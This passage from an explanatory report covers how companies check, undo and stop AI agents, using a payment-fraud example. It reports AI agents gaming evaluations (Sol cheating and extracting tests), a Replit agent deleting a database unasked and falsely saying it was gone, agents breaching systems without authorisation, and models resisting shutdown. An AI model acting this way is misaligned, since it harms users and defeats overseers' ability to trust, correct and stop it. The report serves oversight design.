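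METR regards none of the three estimates as robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to notice counts as success. To judge the model, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which came from OpenAI. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

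METR finds it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to hide it. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so a company can't assume that its agent will cheat at the same rate as the same model did in METR's tests.

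### What makes a check independent

If the company checks only that the ledger agrees with the bank statement, and the accounts agent can write to the ledger, the agent can cheat by adding an entry that makes them agree. A check is independent to the extent that the agent can't influence its result and the checker doesn't share the agent's mistakes.

The bank statement should therefore come directly from the bank, and not from a copy that the agent downloaded.

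Having a different model or a person check the agent's work helps less if the checker starts from the agent's explanation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. It also cites a 2025 study in which people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones if they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice. The company's controller should therefore see the bank line and the supplier file first, and the agent's explanation later or not at all.

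The agent shouldn't know the test cases either, since it could produce work that passes those cases and fails on others. Sol's behaviour shows that hiding the tests isn't always enough, because an agent that can submit work repeatedly may be able to extract them. The tests should run on a computer that the agent can't reach and return as little detail as possible. The agent still needs to know the rules, or the test is unfair. The company can tell it never to pay a changed account without a call to the supplier, but shouldn't tell it which of this week's invoices the controller invented.

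An evaluator's independence also depends on whether it can publish what it finds. As in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could keep non-public information out of METR's report on Sol, including any conclusions that depended on it. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics offers the strictest test of an agent's claim that its work is correct. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof precisely enough for ordinary code to check them. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and basic assumptions. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's solutions to ten old problems, published in August 2026, contained no such gaps.

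The next release was less completely verified. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

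A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had written that argument in it.

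When a result has no Lean proof, the few people who can follow the argument have to check it by reading. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell would have preferred OpenAI to announce the machine-checked results first. OpenAI says in its defence that it presented the collection as raw research data and keeps a public record of corrections. But that leaves much of the checking to mathematicians who did not ask for the work.

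Even an accepted proof leaves open whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so a subtraction that would fall below zero gives zero. An accountant might define an invoice as settled when the amount due minus the amount paid is zero. If the company pays the 4,800 euros twice, Lean still accepts this:

```lean
example : (4800 : Nat) - 9600 = 0 := rfl
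```

The proof is valid, but the definition treats an overpaid invoice as settled. Someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the final statement, but can skip the proof, which is usually much longer.

Reading the formal statement matters more when the same model finds the arguments and writes them in Lean. This was the case for the August results, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Lean still checks each step independently of the model, but if the model misunderstood the problem, it could repeat the misunderstanding in the formal statement.

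A proof checker can't establish that a result is new, either. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers with the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution.

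How the model produced the results is a separate claim. OpenAI says nearly all the October manuscripts came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland calls such claims unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the work. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can check a successful proof but can't tell which kinds of problem the model usually gets wrong.

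### Testing a stated reason

A proof checker can't establish why an agent made a choice. Neither can a longer explanation from the agent, because a model's stated reasoning can omit what led to its answer. Lumbroso proposes a reconstruction test that treats the stated reason as a prediction about what the agent would do in other circumstances.

The agent first writes a record with five parts: the options, its choice, the reason, its confidence and the falsifier, meaning what would make it revise the choice. For the supplier's invoice, the record might look like this:

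| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Pay the new account; pay the old account; hold the payment and ask |
| Choice | Pay the new account |
| Reason | The supplier sent new bank details |
| Confidence | High, because the sender's address is in the supplier file |
| Falsifier | If the address were unknown, or the supplier denied the change, hold the payment and ask |

A second reader, who can be a person or a model, receives only this record. The reader predicts whether the choice would change if a particular fact were different. The company then runs the same version of the model again on the original task, once unchanged and once with that fact altered, without showing it the record. Four such comparisons might turn out as follows (the results are invented):

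| Altered fact | Reader's prediction | What the agent does | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier denies the change | Holds the payment | Holds the payment | The choice depends on this fact, as stated |
| The e-mail comes from an unknown address | Holds the payment | Pays the new account | The stated condition may be decorative |
| The e-mail is no longer marked "urgent" | Pays the new account | Holds the payment | Urgency may have been an unstated reason |
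| The invoice has a different typeface | Pays the new account | Pays the new account | The choice is stable, as expected |

The third row would be especially useful to the company, since fraudsters often press their victims to hurry. But a failed prediction is only a reason to investigate. The fresh run may have lacked some context, or the model's output may vary between runs, so the company has to repeat them. A correct prediction doesn't make the reason true. The agent might consistently hold payments when the address is unknown and still pay a criminal who has taken over the supplier's real e-mail account.

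An agent could learn to write convincing records that have little to do with its choices. Checking only whether a reader finds the record clear would reward this. The fresh runs with an altered fact make it harder, because when the agent writes the record, it doesn't know which fact someone will later alter. But these runs require the same model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

Badly written falsifiers are a more common problem. When Lumbroso audited ten from his own use of this format, all ten gave the consequence of a mistake instead of the condition for changing course. "If this is wrong, we lose 4,800 euros" is true, but it gives the reader nothing to predict. His projects also require an agent that reports a task as finished to list what it did not verify. The accounts agent should list "whether the supplier really asked for the change", so that the manager would know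 to phone the supplier.

Lumbroso has not yet run the reconstruction test on any case. He proposes using it on a sample of decisions, and the cost of repeated runs is unknown. The test suits an accounts agent reasonably well, since a payment task is easy to copy into a test environment. A negotiation that took weeks would be much harder to repeat.

### Claims about a whole system

Developers and deployers also make broader claims, such as that an agent is safe enough to handle payments. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power support such claims with safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems use them too. A very short one for the accounts agent might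 be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can't pay an account that no person has confirmed. |
| Argument | The harness blocks payments to any account missing from the supplier file unless the manager approves it. The agent has no other way to pay. |
| Evidence | The harness blocked all 200 test payments to unknown accounts. A list of the agent's credentials contains no bank password. |

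Setting out the argument separately lets a reviewer look for its assumptions. Here she should ask who can change the supplier file. If the agent can, it could enter the criminal's account there first, and the harness would allow the payment. All 200 test results would still be accurate, but they wouldn't support the claim.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and a developer can accidentally reward cheating. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

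A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. The case must cover how the training discourages misbehaviour and how the company isolates and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and presents both in a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the evidence. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

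The people who write safety cases want the project to go ahead, and the dissenting report addresses this weakness. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, which also decides how much risk is acceptable. The evidence may also be misleading if models behave better when they recognise a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this recognition and set limits on it, beyond which a run is blocked.

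By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. No developer's safety case can cover a customer's supplier file or bank passwords, so the accounts company has to make the safety case for those itself. It also has to withdraw the agent's payment tool if someone finds a way around the harness.

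## Which actions can be undone?

Withdrawing the payment tool prevents further wrong payments, but it doesn't bring back the 4,800 euros. Restoring the supplier file is much easier than recovering that money. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns this difference into a five-level scale that a harness can apply before each tool call.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi count a change as exactly restorable only if it meets three conditions:

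1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy saved before the action.
2. The agent's principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

The accounts agent's edit to the supplier file meets all three conditions if the company keeps snapshots and nobody outside has used the file. The payment meets only the first. The trace contains every detail of the transfer, but the company can't write the money back into its own account, and the criminal's bank has already acted on the request.

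### Five classes of action

The scale runs from R0 to R4. Waghmare and Sufi tested the tools used as examples, which work with databases and with Git, a program that stores versions of code.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | `read_query` reads rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | `git_commit` saves a new version of the code | Act, then notify |
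| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a limited cost | `create_table` adds a table to a database | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | `git_reset` clears the selection of changes for the next version | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | `write_query` changes rows in a database | Never act without explicit authorisation |

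Creating a table is R2 rather than R1 because deleting a table that numbered its rows automatically leaves an empty internal table in the database. Changing rows is R4 because the tool makes each change permanent before it returns, and the old values are gone unless somebody saved them first.

In tests where somebody had saved the files beforehand, a second command restored them. The class therefore depends on preparation as well as on the action. A company can lower a file edit from R4 to R1 by having the harness save a copy and confirm that it exists before the edit runs. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

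An action with several effects is classed by its least recoverable effect. A tool the harness doesn't recognise counts as R4. The 4,800-euro payment is probably R3 while a bank might still freeze it, and R4 once the criminal has withdrawn the money. A payment to a supplier who reliably returns overpayments could be R2. The scale measures only recoverability, so an R2 action can still do serious harm while the company waits for its refund.

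### How well do the classes hold up?

Waghmare and Sufi, who developed the scale, used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are R4. These figures describe available tools, not tool calls, so they are compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible.

MCP already lets a server attach hints to a tool, for example that the tool only reads data or that it can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, and the results differed from their new labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The comparison doesn't show which labels are right. A harness relying on the hints would have skipped a prompt that the new labels require for 20 tools, and added a prompt that they don't require for another 41. The hints can't express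 compensation, so none of them translates into R2.

The human review gives reason to doubt the draft labels. One author rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and only 75 ratings matched the draft labels. The draft put 31 tools in R1, the class of tools an agent may use without asking, but the reviewer put only one of them in R1 and the other 30 in higher classes. The disagreements partly reflect different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate of about half doesn't describe the whole collection.

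Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their guard would have prompted a person about that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires a prompt before every change. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have produced 1,904 prompts and the simpler rule 1,895.

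The guard's advantage over the simpler rule comes entirely from treating any web page the agent opens after reading data as a possible way to send that data out. An agent can do this by putting text into the address it requests. Without this assumption, the guard catches the same 18 attacks as the simpler rule. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 actions.

A tool's name may not be enough to determine its class. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers. Even the R1 label for `git_commit` needs a condition, because the documented way to undo a commit loses information if the programmer was merging two versions.

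### Snapshots, transactions and compensation

*Revisable by Design* defines a reversible action formally. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action *a* reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here exec means carrying out the action, ∘ means the action on the right happens first, and id means everything is as it was before. Engineers have several ways to get close to that state.

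With a snapshot, the harness saves the state of the files and running programs, lets the agent act, and copies the saved state back if something goes wrong. It can save space by storing only what has changed since the last snapshot. But a snapshot covers only systems the company controls. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a report about it on the local computer. Restoring the local computer removes the report but doesn't undo the changes to the database.

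A database transaction prevents half-finished changes. The program makes its changes provisionally, then either commits them all or rolls them all back. If the accounts agent has to reduce both the bank balance and the supplier's open balance in the ledger, and the second change fails, the database discards the first as well. Once the program commits the changes, it can no longer roll them back. Transactions also work poorly for payments through an outside bank, because the bank would have to keep the payment provisional until the agent finished its other work.

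For longer tasks, engineers use sagas, a method from 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a saga splits the task into small transactions and pairs each with a compensation. If a transaction fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed ones in reverse order.

### When the last step fails

Suppose the accounts agent pays a genuine invoice from the supplier in three steps:

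| Step | Action | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Enter the payment in the ledger | Add an opposite entry | Both entries stay in the books |
| Pay | Send 4,800 euros | Ask the supplier to return the money | A delay, perhaps a fee |
| Notify | E-mail the supplier that the invoice is paid | Send a correction | The supplier has read both messages |

The mail server then reports that it couldn't send the e-mail. A harness that followed the saga strictly would ask the supplier to return the money and, once it arrived, reverse the ledger entry. The reverse order matters because if the harness corrected the ledger first and the supplier then refused the refund, the books would show an unpaid invoice, and the agent might pay it again.

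But the supplier is owed the money and is missing only the e-mail, so undoing the payment would make things worse. It makes more sense to resend the e-mail or use another address. The RAC software also retries and then looks for an alternative before it rolls anything back. Somebody still has to decide in advance which steps are worthless without the others. In Perera and colleagues' example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, so the traveller has paid for a trip that can't go ahead as planned.

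Trying again is only safe if the step failed. If the mail server didn't respond, the e-mail may still have gone out, and the supplier may get it twice. If the bank doesn't respond, a second attempt could cost another 4,800 euros. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends treating the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence of what happened. Here, the agent would get that evidence by asking the bank.

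Giving each intended action a fixed key also helps. If every attempt to pay this invoice uses the key "pay-INV-2207", the software can detect a repeat. Cloudflare, which sells tools for building agents, describes a stored ledger that returns the earlier result of a completed action instead of running it again. If the harness crashes after the bank has paid but before the ledger has stored the result, the bank also has to recognise the key to avoid paying twice.

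Compensation can also fail. If the 4,800 euros had gone to a criminal, asking for a refund would not recover the money. The harness should then stop, list what it has and hasn't reversed, and hand the case to a person.

### A colleague's newer work

Restoring an old copy can also erase later changes worth keeping. Suppose the agent puts the criminal's account number into the supplier file on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague adds the supplier's new telephone number. On Wednesday, the company restores the snapshot from before the agent's edit, which brings back the old account number but deletes the new telephone number. A check that compares the file with the snapshot will pass despite this loss.

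If *b* is the colleague's change, the company wants an inverse that removes only the agent's change:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*b*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*b*)

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a text file, each on four versions of the file, and got the same result for all four:

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
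|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and changes nothing | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and changes nothing | Stops and changes nothing |

A three-way merge compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version. It reverses what only the agent changed and keeps what only the colleague changed. If both changed the same line, a person has to decide what it should say.

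In a database, the harness can make the correction conditional. This command restores the old account number only if the field still contains the number the agent entered:

```sql
UPDATE suppliers SET account = '(old number)'
WHERE name = '(supplier)' AND account = '(number in the e-mail)';
```

If a colleague has already entered a third number, the command changes nothing. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, conditional commands of this kind preserved later work every time. But the edits in these tests always happened one after another, so it is unclear what would happen if a colleague saved a change during the restoration. Restoration is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with what the others have done.

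### Agents with built-in undo

Few agent designs include a way to roll back changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents' memory and state, found one in only 27 of 435 works, and some of those methods can correct only the agent's own stored notes.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. They argue that people can judge a result more easily than a proposed command, so the agent should act first and the user should be able to reverse the result. For example, the software would save a copy of an e-mail before deleting it. If an action can't be undone, the software would limit the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read e-mails but not send them.

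Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that applies a similar idea to coding agents. It keeps the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent can inspect the effects of each command and return to an earlier state. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes. The potential benefit is large. Of the real incidents and demonstrated attacks for which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

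Being able to undo actions can also help agents succeed. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. The software keeps a list of the actions taken and reverses them if the repair makes the system worse, so the agents can safely try something else. On two sets of benchmark problems, these agents repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that every report on agents of this kind in live use came from the operator that had built the agent.

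Planarian restores local state from snapshots and reverses changes to remote services with compensating actions. When the agent changes a remote database, for example, the software saves the old values so that it can put them back. After a rollback, it also tells the agent which state is current, because the conversation still describes the work it undid. In tests on system and database administration, these steps added 1% to 3% to task time. Planarian can undo a remote change only if the service offers an action that reverses it.

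SagaLLM, from 2025, has a language model plan both the task and the compensations. RAC leaves planning to the agent but uses ordinary code to record each tool call and run the compensations. Perera and colleagues compared them on tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, running each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent instructed to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
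|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Three runs are too few for firm conclusions, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, all four approaches failed the flight task every time. Telling an agent to clean up after a failure is apparently not enough for harder cases, but recovery code doesn't guarantee success either.

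RAC also treats a tool as having changed nothing if it can't find a compensation for that tool. This is risky because the rollback would skip a payment tool with no matching refund tool, even though the money had gone. Waghmare and Sufi's default of treating an unknown tool as irreversible is safer for the accounts agent.

### Making an agent avoid irreversible steps

Before language-model agents, researchers in reinforcement learning tried to give the agent itself a reason to avoid irreversible effects. One method, relative reachability, lowers the agent's reward when its actions cut off states it could otherwise have reached:

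penalty = (1/*N*) · Σ max(*R*(*s*₀, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. *R* measures from 0 to 1 how easily the agent can reach *x*, *s* is the actual state, and *s*₀ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Suppose there are five states, and the agent could have reached all of them. After deleting the only copy of the supplier file, it can't reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/5, or 0.4.

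A related method, attainable utility preservation, is based on goals instead of states. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so the agent also has a reason not to acquire more power than its task needs.

Researchers have tested these methods mainly in small simulated worlds, and nobody can list every possible state of a company's systems. The penalties also don't distinguish good irreversible actions from bad ones, since paying a genuine invoice is about as hard to reverse as paying a false one.

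*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with language-model agents. Before each change, its software looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change and scores each step from 0 to 1. The sequence gets its lowest step score, and the software blocks the change if that score is below 0.80. If the accounts agent's ledger entry scored 1, its payment 0.7 and its e-mail to the supplier 0, the software would allow only the ledger entry.

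They tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Across the 18 combinations of six models and three businesses, the average score for completed tasks rose in only eight. In the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale of 0 to 1. The strongest model lost 0.12 points there and 0.21 in the shop tasks. These scores don't measure how much harm the blocks prevented, but they suggest that a harness shouldn't simply forbid everything it can't reverse. For a payment, it is usually better to ask a person.

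### The Replit database

An agent can also be wrong about which actions can be undone. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, wrote on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment" and told him that nobody could restore the data.

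That was false. Replit had snapshots that made it possible to reverse the deletion. A spokesman, Patrick Purvis, said the agent had made up its answer and that Replit now has it search the company's documentation to give users more accurate information.

If Lemkin had accepted the answer, he might have given up on data that still existed. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent that wrongly treats the data as backed up may delete the only copy. The harness should therefore independently check that a backup exists before it allows a deletion, and staff should have instructions for restoring data that don't depend on the agent. Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends leaving critical changes to an ordinary script, which can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact reverse operation.

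### What nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi put any message deliberately sent to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later, because deleting a message doesn't make people who have read it forget it. The harm may still be limited. If the accounts agent reveals a password, the company can make it useless by changing it, but there is no similar fix if the agent reveals an employee's medical history.

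Some physical effects can't be undone either. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, point out that once a design becomes official, manufacturing and procurement start to use it. If an agent releases a drawing with the wrong dimensions, an engineer can restore the previous drawing, but that won't restore any metal the factory has already cut or undo an injury caused by a part that failed.

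Other people also make decisions based on what an agent has done. While the accounts company is trying to recover its 4,800 euros, the unpaid supplier may take out a loan to cover wages or give the company's next delivery to another customer. The company can pay the invoice and the interest on the loan, but the other customer already has the goods.

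## How are an agent's mistakes noticed, stopped and put right?

The unpaid supplier might not have needed a loan if the company had noticed the wrong payment the same day instead of two weeks later. After noticing it, somebody has to stop the agent, withdraw its access, tell the people affected, repair the damage and change the system. The accounts company could divide this work as follows:

| Step | Who acts | What they need |
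|---|---|---|
| Notice the mistake | The controller, or the supplier or bank from outside | A daily list of payments to accounts missing from the supplier file; a complaints address that somebody reads |
| Stop the agent | Whoever is on duty | Authority to stop it without asking first; a list of everything it has started |
| Withdraw its credentials | The IT administrator | A list of its tokens and passwords; a way to make each one invalid |
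| Tell those affected | The head of finance | The payment reference; contact details that didn't come from the false e-mail |
| Provide a remedy | The head of finance | Authority to pay the supplier again and cover its costs |
| Prevent a repeat | The author of the rule that failed and the team that runs the harness | The trace; a test copy of the system |

Some steps have to overlap. For example, the call to the bank can't wait until the administrator has found every password.

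### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was looking for information on public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI says the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

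The direct harm was small, but the response is worth studying because the government later released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives these dates, in Australian time:

| Date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
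| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

The government told the public about the incident on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking too long and for writing to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Using that mailbox caused a delay of about a day and a half, whereas OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it.

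OpenAI found the incident while searching billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. By October, it was spending more than $500,000 a day on this review and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might never have become known without the company's e-mail. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government wanted its investigation to examine why its own systems had not detected the access.

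At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon admitted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned to give notice even with partial information. Early notice can cause needless alarm, but Services Australia confirmed the weakness four days after reading the e-mail, including a weekend, so it could probably have acted on a less complete warning in August. The accounts company should likewise call its bank as soon as it suspects fraud, even if it doesn't yet know how the criminal obtained the supplier's details.

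On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest breach, about as long as the 14-week delay in the Medicare case. Both delays include the time taken to discover the breach as well as the time taken to announce it.

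Anthropic told the Australian inquiry in October that it would notify the authorities within days of detecting such an incident. Prompt notification only shortens the wait after detection. In the Medicare case, it would have removed most of the 29 days between detection and notification, but none of the 54 days before detection.

### Why a stop button may not stop the work

Suppose the controller notices a strange account number while the accounts agent is paying the week's invoices, and presses the stop button. A simple button only ends the loop between the model and the harness. The bank will still carry out any payment request it has already received. If the accounts agent has handed 12 transfers to a second agent, the second agent will keep making them. The accounts agent may also have scheduled a job that retries failed payments every evening, and that job will still run because it is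 ordinary code that doesn't need the model.

Stopping at the wrong moment can also create a new mistake. If the agent has marked an invoice as paid in the ledger but hasn't sent the money, the books will show a payment that nobody made. The company therefore needs a procedure for stopping:

1. The harness refuses new tool calls from the task and from every sub-agent, meaning any agent to which the first one has passed work. The shared trace number identifies them.
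2. The administrator switches off any scheduled jobs that these agents created.
3. The administrator withdraws the agents' credentials.
4. Ordinary code or a person asks the bank about every request that has no recorded result.
5. A person completes or reverses each half-finished transaction, using her own credentials because the agents' no longer work.

Withdrawing a credential may not take effect at once. If the payment server checks only a token's signature, limit and expiry time, a withdrawn token that expires in the evening will work until then. The server could check with the identity system before each payment that the token is still valid, but then no payment could go out while that system was down. Alternatively, the company could issue tokens that expire after five minutes and have the harness renew them. If the agent has saved a password in its notes, the administrator also has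 to change the password, since deleting the note won't invalidate other copies.

Somebody must also be willing to stop the agent. OpenAI's staff were not willing to stop theirs when they found the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack. For the accounts agent, a needless stop would delay some invoices by a few hours, which is less harmful than another wrong payment. The company can therefore let anyone on duty stop the agent and require the head of finance's approval only to restart it.

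### Corrigibility

An agent is easier to stop if it doesn't resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Such a system tolerates attempts to switch it off or change it, and doesn't deceive or manipulate the people responsible for it. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct it when it creates other systems. An accounts agent that stopped on request but left its sub-agents running would fail the last condition.

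Soares and colleagues examine whether a designer could achieve this by making the agent indifferent to its stop button. Suppose finishing the invoices is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2. It then gains 8 by keeping people from pressing the button. The designer can add a correction, θ, to the value of shutting down:

θ = expected value if nobody presses − expected value if somebody presses = 10 − 2 = 8

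Both outcomes are now worth 10, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause the button press. But it also has no reason to repair a broken button or build one into its sub-agents. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions.

In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown, even when instructed not to, so that they could finish a simple task. The harness should therefore be able to block tool calls and withdraw credentials without the model's cooperation.

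### A supplier who never used the agent

Being able to contest an agent's decisions matters most to people who can't see or stop the agent. Suppose the accounts company responds to the fraud by having the agent refuse payments to suppliers whose bank accounts have changed. A different supplier then really does change banks, and the agent refuses its 3,000-euro invoice as suspected fraud, but the supplier knows only that the money hasn't arrived.

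The supplier first needs to know that the company has refused the payment and that an automated system was involved. Otherwise, it may wait for weeks, assuming the company is paying late. The company should send this notice to the contact details it already had, since the new ones might belong to a criminal.

The notice should include an action identifier, such as ACT-60117, so that whoever answers the telephone can find the right record. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an organisation can promise people a right to challenge decisions without giving them the identifier they need to use it.

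The reviewer needs to be able to release the payment and see the supplier file as well as the agent's summary. She can then call the old telephone number and settle the question in minutes.

Finally, the answer has to arrive in time. If the supplier needs the money to pay wages on Friday, a correct decision in 30 days will come too late. The company could promise to review refused payments within one working day. It could also give the supplier several months to complain, provided it keeps the trace at least that long.

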